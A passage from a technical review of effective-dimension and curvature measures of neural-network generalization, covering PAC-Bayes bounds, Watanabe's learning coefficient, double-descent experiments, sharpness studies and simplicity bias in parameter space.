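| 4 | 32 | 3.2 |

The decay exponent $s$ has dropped out. As long as $\beta$ is between 1 and $1+2s$, the learning rate depends only on how the signal is spread over the ranks. A steeper spectrum still helps if the true weights are all about the same size, because $\beta$ then equals $s$, but it helps by concentrating the signal in fewer directions. (Above $1+2s$, shrinkage of the leading directions becomes the main source of bias, and further concentration no longer speeds up learning.)

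At the best $z$, the bias equals the variance divided by $\beta-1$, and the total error is proportional to the count divided by $n$, with a factor that depends on $\beta$. So the count can track test error across models if $z$ is set to its best value for each model. At an arbitrary fixed $z$, a small count may only mean that the model misses most of the signal.

Two of the assumptions are doubtful for large networks. The theory requires $\beta$ above 1 to keep the total signal finite in an infinite spectrum, but Meterez and colleagues measured a value below 1 in their language model. The derivation also treats the eigenvectors as fixed before training, whereas a network's features change as it learns.

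### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds make no assumption about the target. They require independent examples, a bounded error measure, and a probability distribution $P$ over parameters, chosen before seeing the data. After training, we choose a second distribution $Q$, usually a Gaussian around the trained weights. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average test error of networks drawn from $Q$ is at most

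$$\text{their average training error}\;+\;\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}.$$

With 50,000 examples, a divergence of 1,000 nats (units of natural logarithm) adds about 10 percentage points to the bound. As Wilson stresses, the prior doesn't have to be correct. A poor prior only makes the bound looser.

The curvature determines how wide $Q$ can be. Let $P$ be a Gaussian with precision $a$ around the initial parameters $\theta_0$, and let $Q$ have MacKay's posterior precision, $nh_k+a$, along each eigenvector. With $z=a/n$, the standard formula for two Gaussians gives

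$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac12\sum_k\ln\Big(1+\frac{h_k}{z}\Big)-\frac12N(z)+\frac a2\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2 .$$

The random perturbations also raise the average training loss by $N(z)/(2n)$. Multiplying this rise by $n$ and adding it to the divergence cancels the soft count, which leaves half the sum of logarithms plus the distance term. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (Balsubramani, 2026) derives the same penalty for flatness.

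For a power law with $s$ above 1, the sum of logarithms is $s$ times the soft count, so the curvature part of the penalty is $\tfrac s2N(z)$. With $h_1/z=10^6$, it is about 1,570 nats at $s=2$, and about 3 million at $s=1$ with 150 million parameters. A wider prior reduces the distance term, which penalizes how far the weights moved, but raises every logarithm.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained the first informative bounds of this kind for networks with far more parameters than examples. They trained networks on 55,000 handwritten digits to separate 0–4 from 5–9. They did not compute a Hessian. Instead, they gave every weight its own variance and used gradient descent to find the center and variances of $Q$ that minimized the bound. Some of their results were:

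| Network | Parameters | Test error | KL (nats) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 600 units | 471,000 | 1.8% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| Two layers of 600 | 832,000 | 1.6% | 6,534 | 18.6% |
| Three layers of 600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
| Two layers of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| One layer of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 201,131 | above 100% |

The test errors are for the trained networks, while the bounds apply to randomly perturbed versions of them, which had errors of about 3%. The bound distinguishes real learning from memorization, since nearly the same network trained on random labels has a divergence 39 times as large. But for the three networks with 600-unit layers, the bound rises with depth while test error falls, so it ranks them in reverse order. A valid upper bound can do this because its distance from the true error can vary between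 networks.

It is also unclear how much the shape of $Q$ contributed. *Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2019) found that giving each weight its own variance improved the bound negligibly over using one variance for all weights. Using the curvature to shape $Q$ could still help, because the curvature's eigenvectors usually mix many weights, and separate variances for individual weights cannot align $Q$ with those directions.

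Yang, Mao and Chaudhari (2022), in *Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?*, used the Hessian's eigenvalues to calculate a bound on test error from a formula, without numerical optimization. For a digit classifier with two layers of 600 units, the bound was 32%. This is looser than Dziugaite and Roy's 18.6% for a network of about the same size, but it makes the curvature's contribution easier to see. They also defined a hard count, the number of eigenvalues with absolute value at least $a/(2(n-1))$. It was about 2,500 for this network, or 0.3% of its roughly 800,000 parameters.

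Their formula relies on a sloppy spectrum. If the eigenvalues below the cutoff shrink by a factor of $e^{-c}$ per rank, their logarithmic terms add up to only about $1/c$, however many parameters the network has. With 100 eigenvalues per tenfold range of curvature, that is about 43 nats. A power-law tail with $s=1$ contributes far more. In the example with 150 million parameters and $h_1/z=10^6$, the eigenvalues below the cutoff account for about three quarters of the sum.

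Yang and colleagues trace the sloppy spectrum to the data. They prove that the total curvature is at most the total variation in the inputs times a constant and a factor that depends on the size of the weights. They also prove that if the activations feeding a layer have a rapidly decaying spectrum, so does that layer's block of the Fisher matrix. In their experiments, networks trained on inputs without a rapidly decaying spectrum generalized poorly. This fits their explanation, but changing the inputs can also make the task harder.

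Balsubramani is much more pessimistic. For a network with 1.47 million parameters and 50,000 training images, he shows that a prior with equal width in all directions gives an informative bound only if the curvature is nearly the same in all of them. The arithmetic mean of $1/h_k$ would have to be less than 1.15 times the geometric mean. For a power law with $s=1$, the ratio is about 1.36, so the bound would be uninformative.

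This does not contradict Yang and colleagues, because the two analyses use different distributions for $Q$. Balsubramani's bound sets the precision of $Q$ along each eigenvector in proportion to $h_k$, without adding the prior's precision $a$. $Q$ is then much wider than the prior along very flat directions, which makes the divergence large. If $nh_k$ is a thousandth of $a$, the direction adds 496 nats to the divergence when the precision is $nh_k$, but less than a millionth of a nat when it is $nh_k+a$. The negative result therefore comes from an unsuitable choice of $Q$, and a curvature-based bound can still be useful when some directions are flat.

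His version of the bound also ranked networks badly. Across 12 training runs with different optimizers, networks with a larger divergence tended to have a smaller generalization gap (rank correlation −0.50), although across the range of batch sizes the two tended to increase together, as expected.

Most of the tighter and larger-scale bounds since then don't use curvature. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) works with distributions over data instead of weights. For an image classifier with 4.2 million parameters and a test error of 0.82%, it reports a bound of 8.78%, compared with 947% for a conventional weight-based bound.

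*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) bounds the loss of language models by compressing them, storing each parameter in 4 bits. The bound grows with the total number of bits per training token. In a typical case with 3 bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, the loss on new tokens exceeds the training loss by at most about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is around 2 nats and random guessing gives about 11, so the bound is informative, but it is far too loose to distinguish between two good models.

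They use curvature only as an explanation. They argue that if the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues and its spectrum decays fast enough, larger models should tolerate coarser rounding. The spectra they measured decayed fast enough, but some had negative eigenvalues, and the rounding method in the argument takes too much computation to run in practice.

The box-counting bound is stricter than any of these because it covers every network in a ball at once. It was uninformative at realistic settings.

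### Watanabe's theorem

A Bayesian prediction averages the predictions of all parameter settings, weighted by their posterior probability. Watanabe proved that its expected loss on new data is

$$L_0+\frac{\lambda}{n}$$

to leading order, where $L_0$ is the lowest loss the model can reach. This is an estimate of the loss itself, not an upper limit on it.

The result is closely tied to the free energy $F_n$. Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, point out that the Bayesian loss on one more example is exactly the increase from $F_n$ to $F_{n+1}$. On average, the free energy grows as $nL_0+\lambda\ln n$. One more example adds $L_0$ to the first term and about $\lambda/n$ to the second. (Turning this argument into a proof takes more care, because terms omitted from $F_n$ could in principle fluctuate.)

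The excess is tiny for a language model. For the 150-million-parameter example, the estimated λ is 2.5 million at $s=1$ and $\tau/a=10^6$. With 3 billion training tokens, this gives an excess of about 0.0008 nats per token. The largest possible λ, 75 million, gives 0.025 nats per token. Both calculations assume that tokens are independent examples, which they are not.

For a linear model with a Gaussian prior, we can find the excess at finite $n$. The curvature part of the free energy is $\tfrac12\sum_k\ln(1+nh_k/a)$, the same sum as in the complexity term of the PAC-Bayes bound. Its derivative with respect to $n$ gives the excess, $N(z)/(2n)$, which matches the ridge regression result but is measured in nats instead of squared error. The effective λ is again half the soft count $N(z)$, so it keeps growing with $n$.

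Real learning curves suggest that language models are still far from the limit in which λ is constant. If λ were fixed, ten times as much data would reduce the excess loss tenfold. In the scaling formula that Finzi and colleagues use, the data-dependent part of the loss falls with exponent 0.37, so ten times as much data reduces it by a factor of only 2.3. The ridge formula can produce that exponent if $\beta$ is around 1.6.

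Chen and colleagues use the relation in reverse, estimating a count from how quickly test loss falls as the training set grows. For an image classifier with 298,542 parameters, they estimated about 5,800. This method measures capacity, but it cannot explain the test losses because it is calculated from them.

### The singular fluctuation and WAIC

The generalization gap, the difference between test and training loss, depends on the singular fluctuation $\nu$ rather than on $\lambda$. The expected training loss of Bayesian prediction is $L_0+(\lambda-2\nu)/n$, so the expected gap is $2\nu/n$. If the Hessian has no zero eigenvalues and the model can represent the true distribution, $\lambda$ and $\nu$ both equal half the number of parameters. In singular models they can differ, so a small $\lambda$ doesn't guarantee a small gap.

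We can estimate $\nu$ without test data. We draw parameter settings from the posterior, compute the log-probability that each setting assigns to each training label, and take the variance across settings for each label. The sum of these variances, $V$, is approximately $2\nu$. Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) adds $V/n$ to the Bayesian training loss to estimate the test loss. For example, if the variance is 0.1 for each of 100 training labels, then $V$ is 10 and the correction is 0.1 nats. WAIC needs good posterior samples, so it has the same sampling problems as the estimates of λ.

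### A smaller λ can mean a worse prediction

λ alone cannot rank models, as the earlier example of a simple solution (loss 0.31, λ = 10) and a complex one (loss 0.30, λ = 50) shows. With 10,000 examples, their expected test losses are 0.311 and 0.305. The complex solution predicts better from about 4,000 examples onward, but the posterior gives the simple one more weight until about 43,000. The thresholds differ because the free energy adds up the losses on all the examples so far, including the early ones on which the complex solution did badly, while test loss concerns only the next example.

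Gradient descent adds a further difficulty because it returns a single parameter setting instead of an average over the posterior. In ridge regression, the penalized fit gives the same predictions as the Bayesian average. But in a deep network, the solution also depends on the starting weights, the learning rate and the order of the examples, so training may settle on a solution that has almost no posterior probability. Even when training reaches the region where the posterior is concentrated, a single best-fitting setting near a singular minimum can fit noise that averaging would smooth out, so its excess loss can be larger than $\lambda/n$.

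## Do these measures predict test error in experiments?

In several experiments on small image classifiers, an effective dimension rose and fell with the error or loss on new images. But in each experiment, something simpler could explain the result, such as the size of the network or how closely it fitted its training data. Studies that compare dozens of measures across thousands of networks would be a harder test, but they have mostly looked at weight norms and sharpness (how steeply the loss rises around the trained weights), not at effective dimensions.

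A useful measure should rank networks that differ in architecture, data set and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and batch size), not just in one respect. It should also add information beyond the training loss and the parameter count, which we already have. Researchers should fix the resolution $z$ before they look at the test results. Wang and Roberts got strong correlations of opposite sign for the same 32 CIFAR-10 networks by changing how they set $z$, so anyone who chooses it afterward has a good chance of finding a choice that fits the results.

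### The soft count through double descent

The best-known favorable result comes from Maddox and colleagues, who in 2020 trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-100, each for 200 passes through the data with the same learning rates and weight decay. As the networks got wider, the test loss fell, rose and fell again (double descent). The researchers computed the soft count from about 100 leading eigenvalues of the Hessian, using only the training images. Once the networks were wide enough to bring the training loss close to zero, the soft count fell along with the test loss.

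They repeated the comparison with 20% of the training labels corrupted, and with convolutional networks that varied in both width and depth. Among networks with a training loss below 0.1, the correlations with test loss were:

| Measure | ResNet-18, varying width | The same with 20% corrupted labels | Convolutional networks, varying width and depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft count | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
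| Logarithm of the path norm | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Path norm | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| PAC-Bayes flatness, noise scaled to each weight | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| PAC-Bayes flatness, equal noise for all weights | −0.84 | 0.66 | −0.86 |

To get the path norm, we multiply the weights along each path from an input to an output, square the products, add the squares and take the square root. The two flatness measures are large when adding a little random noise to the weights is enough to raise the training error by 0.1 on average.

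The soft count did much better than the standard versions of the other measures. But the logarithm of the path norm, which doesn't require curvature, matched it in one experiment and beat it in the other two. Maddox and colleagues chose the logarithm with the benefit of hindsight, after the path norm itself had done badly. They argue that the soft count explains why a network should generalize, while the path norm is merely associated with generalization. That may be true, but these correlations can't show it, because a measure that lacks such an explanation predicts test loss just as well.

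In the ResNet experiment too, width alone might have predicted test loss as well as the soft count did. Among the networks that fitted their training data, the wider ones had both lower test losses and lower soft counts, so any quantity that changes steadily with width would correlate with test loss. For example, if test loss were proportional to one over the square root of width, its correlation with width would be −0.96 across seven evenly spaced widths from 16 to 64. This is probably why the equal-noise flatness measure had a correlation of −0.84 with test loss. As Maddox and colleagues explain, a given amount of noise per weight moves a network further when it has more weights, so the measure increases with the number of weights.

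The experiment on width and depth is better evidence, because the networks had the same number of parameters, yet those with higher test losses also had higher soft counts. Wide, shallow networks fitted the training data but had high test losses and high soft counts, while deeper networks had lower values of both.

It is less clear whether the soft count added any information beyond the training loss. A cutoff of 0.1 still lets the training loss vary a lot, and with cross-entropy the curvature shrinks as the loss does. Suppose network A gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 on every training example, and network B gives it 0.999. B's training loss is about a tenth of A's, and in a yes/no classifier its examples also have about a tenth of the weight in the Gauss–Newton matrix. If the networks are otherwise alike, all of B's eigenvalues are about a tenth as large as A's. In the earlier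 example with 150 million parameters and $s=1$, that could lower the soft count from 731,000 to 96,000. Wider networks often reach a lower training loss in the same number of passes, so the soft count may partly be an indirect measure of the training loss. Training every network to the same loss would remove this problem.

Maddox and colleagues also give no value of $z$ for these networks. In a separate linear example, they used $z = 5$ and found that other values gave qualitatively similar results, but they report no such check for the ResNets. A soft count over 100 eigenvalues barely differs between networks if all 100 are far above $z$, so the result must depend on where $z$ falls among the leading eigenvalues.

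On correctly labeled images, double descent appeared in the test loss but not in the test error. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, so the second descent in the loss may have had more to do with how confident the networks were in their mistakes than with how many they made. The soft count still had a correlation of 0.92 with test error. With corrupted labels, the test error also showed double descent, and its correlation with the soft count was 0.88.

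Maddox and colleagues also reproduced double descent in linear regression, using 200 training examples, 20 features that carried information about the target, and a growing number of pure-noise features. They report that the soft count rose and fell with the test error. But adding a feature to a linear model can't lower the nonzero eigenvalues of its Hessian, so the soft count can't fall at a fixed $z$. Something else must have changed as they added features, such as the scale of the features or $z$ itself, and they don't mention it. This fits the objection by Curth and colleagues that MacKay's count cannot explain the second descent in linear regression.

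Their cleanest experiment used the small networks for which they computed every eigenvalue. They trained each kind of network 25 times to separate 3,000 points arranged in two spirals. As they added layers, up to 15, the test loss and the soft count both rose and then fell. When they widened a three-layer network, test performance leveled off once the training loss reached zero, and the soft count stayed mostly constant too. A measure that only tracked the number of parameters would have kept changing. But all the networks learned the same toy problem, and the training loss could still explain the result.

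### Box-counting, network size and random labels

In 2021, Abbas and colleagues tested their local version of the box-counting dimension on networks with two hidden layers. In one experiment they varied the size of the network, from 20,000 to 100,000 parameters on MNIST and from 500,000 to 10 million on CIFAR-10. In another they kept the size fixed and replaced between 20% and 100% of the training labels with random ones. They trained each network ten times from different starting weights and plotted the averages. The plotted dimension and the test error both fell as the networks grew, and both rose with the share of random labels. Abbas and colleagues did not report correlation coefficients.

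The size experiment is weaker evidence than it seems because it plots the dimension divided by the number of parameters. For a CIFAR-10 network with about 10 million parameters, the paper reports a dimension of 2.19 million, or 22% of the parameter count. The smallest CIFAR-10 networks had 500,000 parameters, and the formula can't give a dimension noticeably larger than that. So the dimension must have grown at least fourfold while the test error fell. Only the fraction fell, and dividing by the parameter count makes it easy for a measure to fall as networks get larger.

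The random-label experiment doesn't have this problem, because all the networks trained on a given data set were the same size. The dimension itself rose as the networks had to memorize more noise, as we would want. But telling memorization from learning is easier than ranking networks that have all learned from correct labels. Dziugaite and Roy computed a PAC-Bayes divergence that was also far larger for random labels, yet it ranked networks of different depths in reverse order.

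It is also unclear whether the dimension rose because the networks used more parameters. Abbas and colleagues approximated the empirical Fisher matrix, which mainly reflects the few examples that the network fits worst, because well-fitted examples contribute almost nothing to it. The matrix shrinks as the network fits more examples, but rescaling the eigenvalues to a fixed total hides this. Randomizing more labels may have left more examples poorly fitted, especially as training stopped after 600 passes whether or not the network had fitted everything. That alone could spread the eigenvalues more evenly and raise the dimension.

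Abbas and colleagues did at least use the same resolution for every network, with $n=60{,}000$ and $\gamma=1$. Their generalization bound used a much smaller $\gamma$. (The paper also lists 60,000 training and 20,000 test images for both data sets, which is more than either contains.)

### The shape of the spectrum

Some researchers have tried to predict generalization from the shape of the spectrum instead of from a count. Xie and colleagues proposed the fitted slope of the power law as a predictor of test performance for LeNet trained on MNIST with different optimizers.

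In *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*, Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025) report that the power-law structure of a language model's Hessian can effectively predict generalization during training, while sharpness measures that often work for image classifiers become nearly useless for language models. In a more cautious version of the abstract, on the website of ByteDance's AI research group, Seed, they write that the structure can often predict generalization "in some occasions" and that sharpness measures largely fail.

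This result would be important if it holds up, because most of the other experiments use small image classifiers. But it is about the shape of the spectrum, which does not determine the effective dimension.

Predicting generalization during training is also a fairly easy task. A language model's loss on new text usually falls steadily as it trains, so anything else that changes steadily will correlate with it. If the model trains on each piece of text only once, its loss on the next training batch is already a loss on new text, and no measure of curvature is likely to improve on that. A more demanding test would compare different models that have reached the same training loss. Even during training, the tail exponent may not always track progress. The spectra measured by Meterez and colleagues changed little between the middle and the end of training, so the exponent would have been a poor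 predictor of the model's progress over that period.

Zhang and colleagues expected networks with more effective directions to generalize better. They report a strong and consistent correlation between generalization and Rényi sharpness, the negative of the Rényi entropy of a single layer's Hessian. Maddox and colleagues instead found that networks with a lower soft count generalized better.

Both findings can be true, because the counts respond differently to the largest eigenvalues. In the power-law spectrum with $s=1$ and 150 million eigenvalues, halving only the largest eigenvalue raises the participation ratio, which is the Rényi count of order 2, from 229 to 399, because the curvature is now more evenly spread. The same change lowers the soft count by about 0.01 at $z=0.01$. If networks that generalize well differ from others mainly in having less extreme top eigenvalues, their Rényi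 count will be higher and their soft count slightly lower. In that case, neither result would be strong evidence of how many parameters the networks use.

The theory behind Rényi sharpness doesn't obviously predict a strong correlation with test error. In one of Zhang and colleagues' bounds, the entropy can change the complexity term by at most 6.6 nats for a layer with 590,000 weights, while the complexity terms in Dziugaite and Roy's PAC-Bayes bounds were thousands of nats.

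Zhang and colleagues also used a variant of the measure as a penalty during training, and it was competitive with the best existing methods that penalize sharpness. However, a measure can work well as a penalty without being a good predictor of test error. For example, weight decay often improves test performance, but the size of the weights can be a poor guide to which of two trained networks will generalize better.

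### Comparisons across thousands of networks

In 2019, Yiding Jiang and colleagues compared more than 40 generalization measures on over 10,000 trained networks, in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They scored each measure by its rank correlation with the generalization gap. A pair of networks is in the right order if the one with the higher measure also has the larger gap. The score is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so random guessing gives 0 and a perfect ranking gives 1. To keep one hyperparameter from dominating the result, they compared networks that differed in a single hyperparameter, then averaged the scores over the hyperparameters.

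Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, report that two measures combining sharpness with the size of the weights scored 0.360 and 0.398, which means they ordered roughly 68% and 70% of pairs correctly. Leaving out the size of the weights made little difference.

Overall, sharpness measures did better in this study than measures based on weight norms, margins (how decisively a network favors the correct label) or how training proceeded. This is mildly encouraging for measures based on curvature. But none of these measures counts directions, and a single steep direction can make a sharpness measure large. The study is therefore at most indirect evidence about effective dimension, though its method would be a good way to test it.

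An average score can also hide failures. If a measure orders 90% of pairs correctly in nine settings and 10% in a tenth, it averages 82% but does worse than chance in the tenth. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, by Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), therefore examines how badly measures fail in their worst settings. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) conclude from both studies that no single measure explains generalization under every kind of change to a network or its training.

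Later work raised further doubts about sharpness. As Zhang and colleagues recount, Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues found in 2023 that sharpness may not correlate strongly with generalization across a range of modern architectures and training settings. Simran Kaur and colleagues found in the same year that the largest Hessian eigenvalue does not always predict generalization, even among networks trained in standard ways. Sharpness depends on the overall scale of the curvature, so a count that ignores this scale could in principle do better. A soft count at a fixed $z$ also depends on this scale, so it should share some of the same failures.

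Most studies of sharpness have used networks with only about 10 million parameters. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) attributes this to the amount of computation that the repeated matrix-vector products require, and describes the relation between curvature and the performance of large language models as an open question.

### Curvature at the trained weights and farther away

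Cheng and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had lost information by merging sharpness and complexity into one number. They kept the two separate and made a prediction only when both measures favored the same network. Their error rate is the share of these predictions that are wrong, so random guessing would give 50%.

They measured sharpness in two ways. One is the trace of the Hessian, after multiplying each row and column by the size of the corresponding weight so that rescaling layers doesn't change the result. The other adds random noise to every weight, with a typical size of half the weight itself, and records how much the loss rises. For very small noise the two measures agree up to a constant factor. For complexity they used, among other things, the length of the weight vector and the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs. Some of the error rates were:

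| Networks compared | Trace and weights | Large noise and weights | Trace and outputs | Large noise and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| ResNet-18 without batch normalization | 49.5% | 3.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| VGG-13 without batch normalization | 61.0% | 3.0% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| WideResNet without batch normalization | 51.0% | 40.0% | 27.7% | 31.3% |
| Several architectures together | 65.6% | 29.9% | 4.1% | 2.1% |
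| Several architectures and optimizers | 64.6% | 27.0% | 11.5% | 6.6% |
| Several architectures and data sets | 41.0% | 30.7% | 2.2% | 2.7% |

(Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network during training. In the last row, Cheng and colleagues combined six groups of networks. With three groups, the error rates for the trace and the weights were much lower, at 8.5%.)

Cheng and colleagues' results are relevant to the soft count, although they did not test an effective dimension. When $z$ is much larger than the top eigenvalue, the soft count is the trace divided by $z$, so the trace acts as a soft count at a very coarse resolution. Combined with the length of the weight vector, the trace did about as badly as guessing, or worse, for the three networks without batch normalization, when they mixed several architectures, and when they mixed both architectures and optimizers. It did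 better than guessing when they mixed architectures and data sets, though only modestly better with six groups of networks. A finer resolution might do better, but that would need to be tested.

They also tried the largest eigenvalue in place of the trace and often got similar results. The trace divided by the largest eigenvalue is one of the concentration measures, so if it mattered much for generalization, we would expect the trace and the largest eigenvalue to perform differently more often. This is indirect evidence that the amount of curvature mattered more in these networks than how it was spread.

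The improvement with larger noise is a problem for every measure based on the Hessian, because noise half as large as the weights probably takes the network far outside the region where the quadratic approximation holds. If sharpness predicts generalization best at that distance, then the eigenvalues at the trained weights leave out much of the information that predicts generalization. The size of the noise, like $z$, also has to be chosen. Cheng and colleagues tried several sizes and found that larger ones often worked better, but they have no theory for choosing one.

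The low error rates for the size of the outputs also call for some caution. Cheng and colleagues define the generalization gap by the loss, not the error rate. If a classifier's output for a wrong label exceeds its output for the right one by 5, its cross-entropy on that example is about 5. Doubling all the outputs raises this to about 10 without changing any predicted label. Larger outputs therefore increase the gap almost by definition, and their size might be a much worse predictor of how many test images a network gets wrong.

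The error rates also leave out every pair of networks on which sharpness and complexity disagree. A combination can have a low error rate because it makes few predictions, so a 3% error rate doesn't mean that it ranks 97% of all pairs correctly. Even the best combinations got about three in ten predictions wrong for the WideResNet without batch normalization.

### Training changes that leave performance alone

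If a measure captures why a network generalizes, it should stay about the same when we change the training in a way that barely affects the test error. Zhang and Louis tested this by training ResNet-50 on 100 to 50,000 Fashion-MNIST images and changing either the optimizer or the learning rate.

Under stochastic gradient descent with momentum (which carries part of each update over into the next) and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the number of training images grew. Under Adam at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. Under Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, it started between 100,000 and a million and fell by four orders of magnitude. The test error hardly differed between the three versions.

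The same tenfold change in Adam's learning rate reversed the direction in which the path norm moved as they corrupted more of the labels. The logarithm of the path norm did very well in the experiments of Maddox and colleagues, but all of their ResNets used the same optimizer and learning rates. The path norm's success there did not carry over to other ways of training, and Maddox and colleagues did not test whether the soft count's would.

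A soft count at a fixed $z$ may have similar problems. With Adam at the higher learning rate, the path norm kept rising after the network had classified every training image correctly, which took about 114 passes through the training set. Zhang and Louis suggest that training continues to enlarge the outputs even after the predicted labels have stopped changing. In a yes/no classifier, if the margin grows from 5 to 10 on every example, each example's weight $p(1-p)$ in the Gauss–Newton matrix falls from 0.0066 to 0.000045. Larger outputs are also more sensitive to the weights, which offsets some of this, but if the growth comes from doubling the last layer's weights, the curvature still falls more than 30-fold. The soft count would then drop even though the predicted labels stayed the same.

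Normalization can make a network's output independent of the overall size of its weights. For such a network, Zhang and Louis also prove that two different training schedules can produce the same predictions at every step while the weights differ in size. Measures that depend on the size of the weights can then differ by orders of magnitude, although the test error is identical. Multiplying all the weights of such a network by 10 divides the curvature by 100. In the 150-million-parameter example with $s=1$, this would leave the participation ratio unchanged but, if $z$ stayed the same, would lower the soft count from 5.0 million to 96,000.

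Some measures have the opposite weakness of responding to too little, so they can look stable but fail to tell an easy task from a hard one. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and computed a PAC-Bayes measure that combines the size of the weights with sharpness. It was much less sensitive to the optimizer than the path norm was, but it was nearly the same for all three data sets, even though their test errors clearly differed and fell at different rates with more data.

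### Where this leaves the learning coefficient

Maddox et al., Abbas et al. and Cheng et al. did not estimate the learning coefficient λ. The closest evidence comes from the large-noise measure, because the usual estimator of λ also moves the weights at random and records the average rise in loss. Ji et al. found that in Pythia-1B, the pull toward the trained weights was strong enough to determine the estimator's samples almost entirely. In that case, the two measurements differ mainly in how they scale the noise for each weight. The large-noise results therefore give some reason to think that an estimate of λ could help predict the generalization gap, at least for image classifiers and alongside a measure of complexity. But they support the estimate at one particular distance from the trained weights, not the exponent in the strict limit.

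Watanabe's results also give no reason to expect λ alone to rank networks by test error. A fair test would therefore compare networks with the same training loss and fix the temperature and the tether beforehand.

Zhang and Louis do report success with a related quantity, the probability that a network with random weights fits the training set. This probability is a volume of good solutions, and λ describes how such a volume shrinks as the required loss falls. A PAC-Bayes bound based on it correctly ranked MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 by difficulty and reproduced how quickly the test error fell with more data. The bound also rose smoothly as they corrupted more labels.

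The calculation replaces the trained network with a Gaussian process, a model whose features don't change during training. The bound therefore doesn't depend on the optimizer or the learning rate. It is the same for every trained network with a given architecture and training set, so it can't be used to predict which of them will do best on new data.

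## Does effective dimension explain why training finds simple functions?

A network that can memorize random labels can also fit real labels in many ways that generalize badly, yet training usually finds a way that generalizes well. One popular explanation, based on volume, has three premises: simple functions take up more of parameter space than complex ones, a lower effective dimension means a larger region, and training tends to end in large regions. Wilson uses a version of this argument to explain why bigger networks often generalize better. Adding parameters increases the share of the space that flat solutions occupy, so training finds them more easily.

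There is good evidence that simple functions take up more space, at least in small networks. The link to effective dimension is much weaker.

### Do simple functions take up more space?

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, tried up to 10 billion random settings of a small network with seven yes/no inputs and one yes/no output. They counted how often each function appeared. There are $2^{128}$ possible functions, so if all were equally likely, the same one would almost never appear twice. Instead, the probability of the function at rank $r$ was close to

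$$P(r)=\frac{1}{r\,\ln 2^{128}}\approx\frac{1}{89\,r}.$$

By this formula, the most common function has a probability of about 1%. The common functions were simple, meaning that each one's list of 128 outputs compressed well. Valle Pérez and colleagues extend the formula over 39 orders of magnitude, but 10 billion samples are enough to check only about ten of them.

The preference for simple functions has to be strong to matter, because complex functions are far more numerous. The number of functions that take $K$ bits to describe grows roughly as $2^K$. If the probability that random weights produce a given function falls as $2^{-K}$, the two effects cancel, and simple and complex functions appear about equally often. If it falls only as $2^{-0.9K}$, functions of 120 bits are together about 1,000 times as common as functions of 20 bits.

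Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, varied this preference by changing the spread of the random weights in a tanh network. With a narrow spread, the two effects roughly canceled. With a spread eight times as wide, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions dominated overall. They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs. When the target was simple, the version with the wide spread made many more errors on the other 64. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but changing the spread also changes where training starts, which could itself affect the errors.

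These experiments add up all the parameter settings that compute a function, whereas an effective dimension describes the region around one trained network. Reordering the units in a hidden layer moves the network to a different point in parameter space without changing its function, and a layer of 40 units has about $8\times10^{47}$ orderings. A function could therefore be common because many regions compute it, even if each region is small.

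### Volume depends mostly on the flattest directions

If the loss is quadratic, the parameters with excess loss below $\varepsilon$ fill an ellipsoid that extends $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/h_k}$ along the $k$-th eigenvector. The logarithm of its volume is

$$\ln V=C+\frac p2\ln\varepsilon-\frac12\sum_{k=1}^{p}\ln h_k ,$$

where $C$ depends only on the number of parameters $p$. Making a direction ten times flatter adds 1.15 to the log-volume, whether its curvature falls from 1 to 0.1 or from 0.000001 to 0.0000001. The soft count would barely register the second change at most resolutions.

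This is a serious problem for a power-law spectrum. With $h_1=1$, $s=1$ and 150 million parameters, the last term is

$$\frac12\sum_{k=1}^{p}\ln k\approx\frac p2(\ln p-1)\approx1.34\text{ billion}.$$

The top 3 million directions, about as many as a 1,200-step Lanczos run can resolve, contribute 21 million of this, or 1.6%. If the other 147 million eigenvalues were all 10% smaller, the log-volume would rise by 7.7 million, while doubling the top 3 million would lower it by only 1 million. So a small error in the unmeasured tail can outweigh a large change in everything we can measure. Every ReLU network also has exactly flat directions, and even one makes the volume infinite.

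### A prior cuts off the tail

A prior of finite width solves the problem of infinite volume, because even a perfectly flat direction can contribute no more than the prior's full width. With the same Gaussian prior as for the soft count, and $z=a/n$ as before, the share of the prior that remains after weighting by fit to the data satisfies

$$-\ln V_{\text{prior}}=\frac12\sum_k\ln\Big(1+\frac{h_k}{z}\Big)+\text{a penalty for distance from the prior's center}.$$

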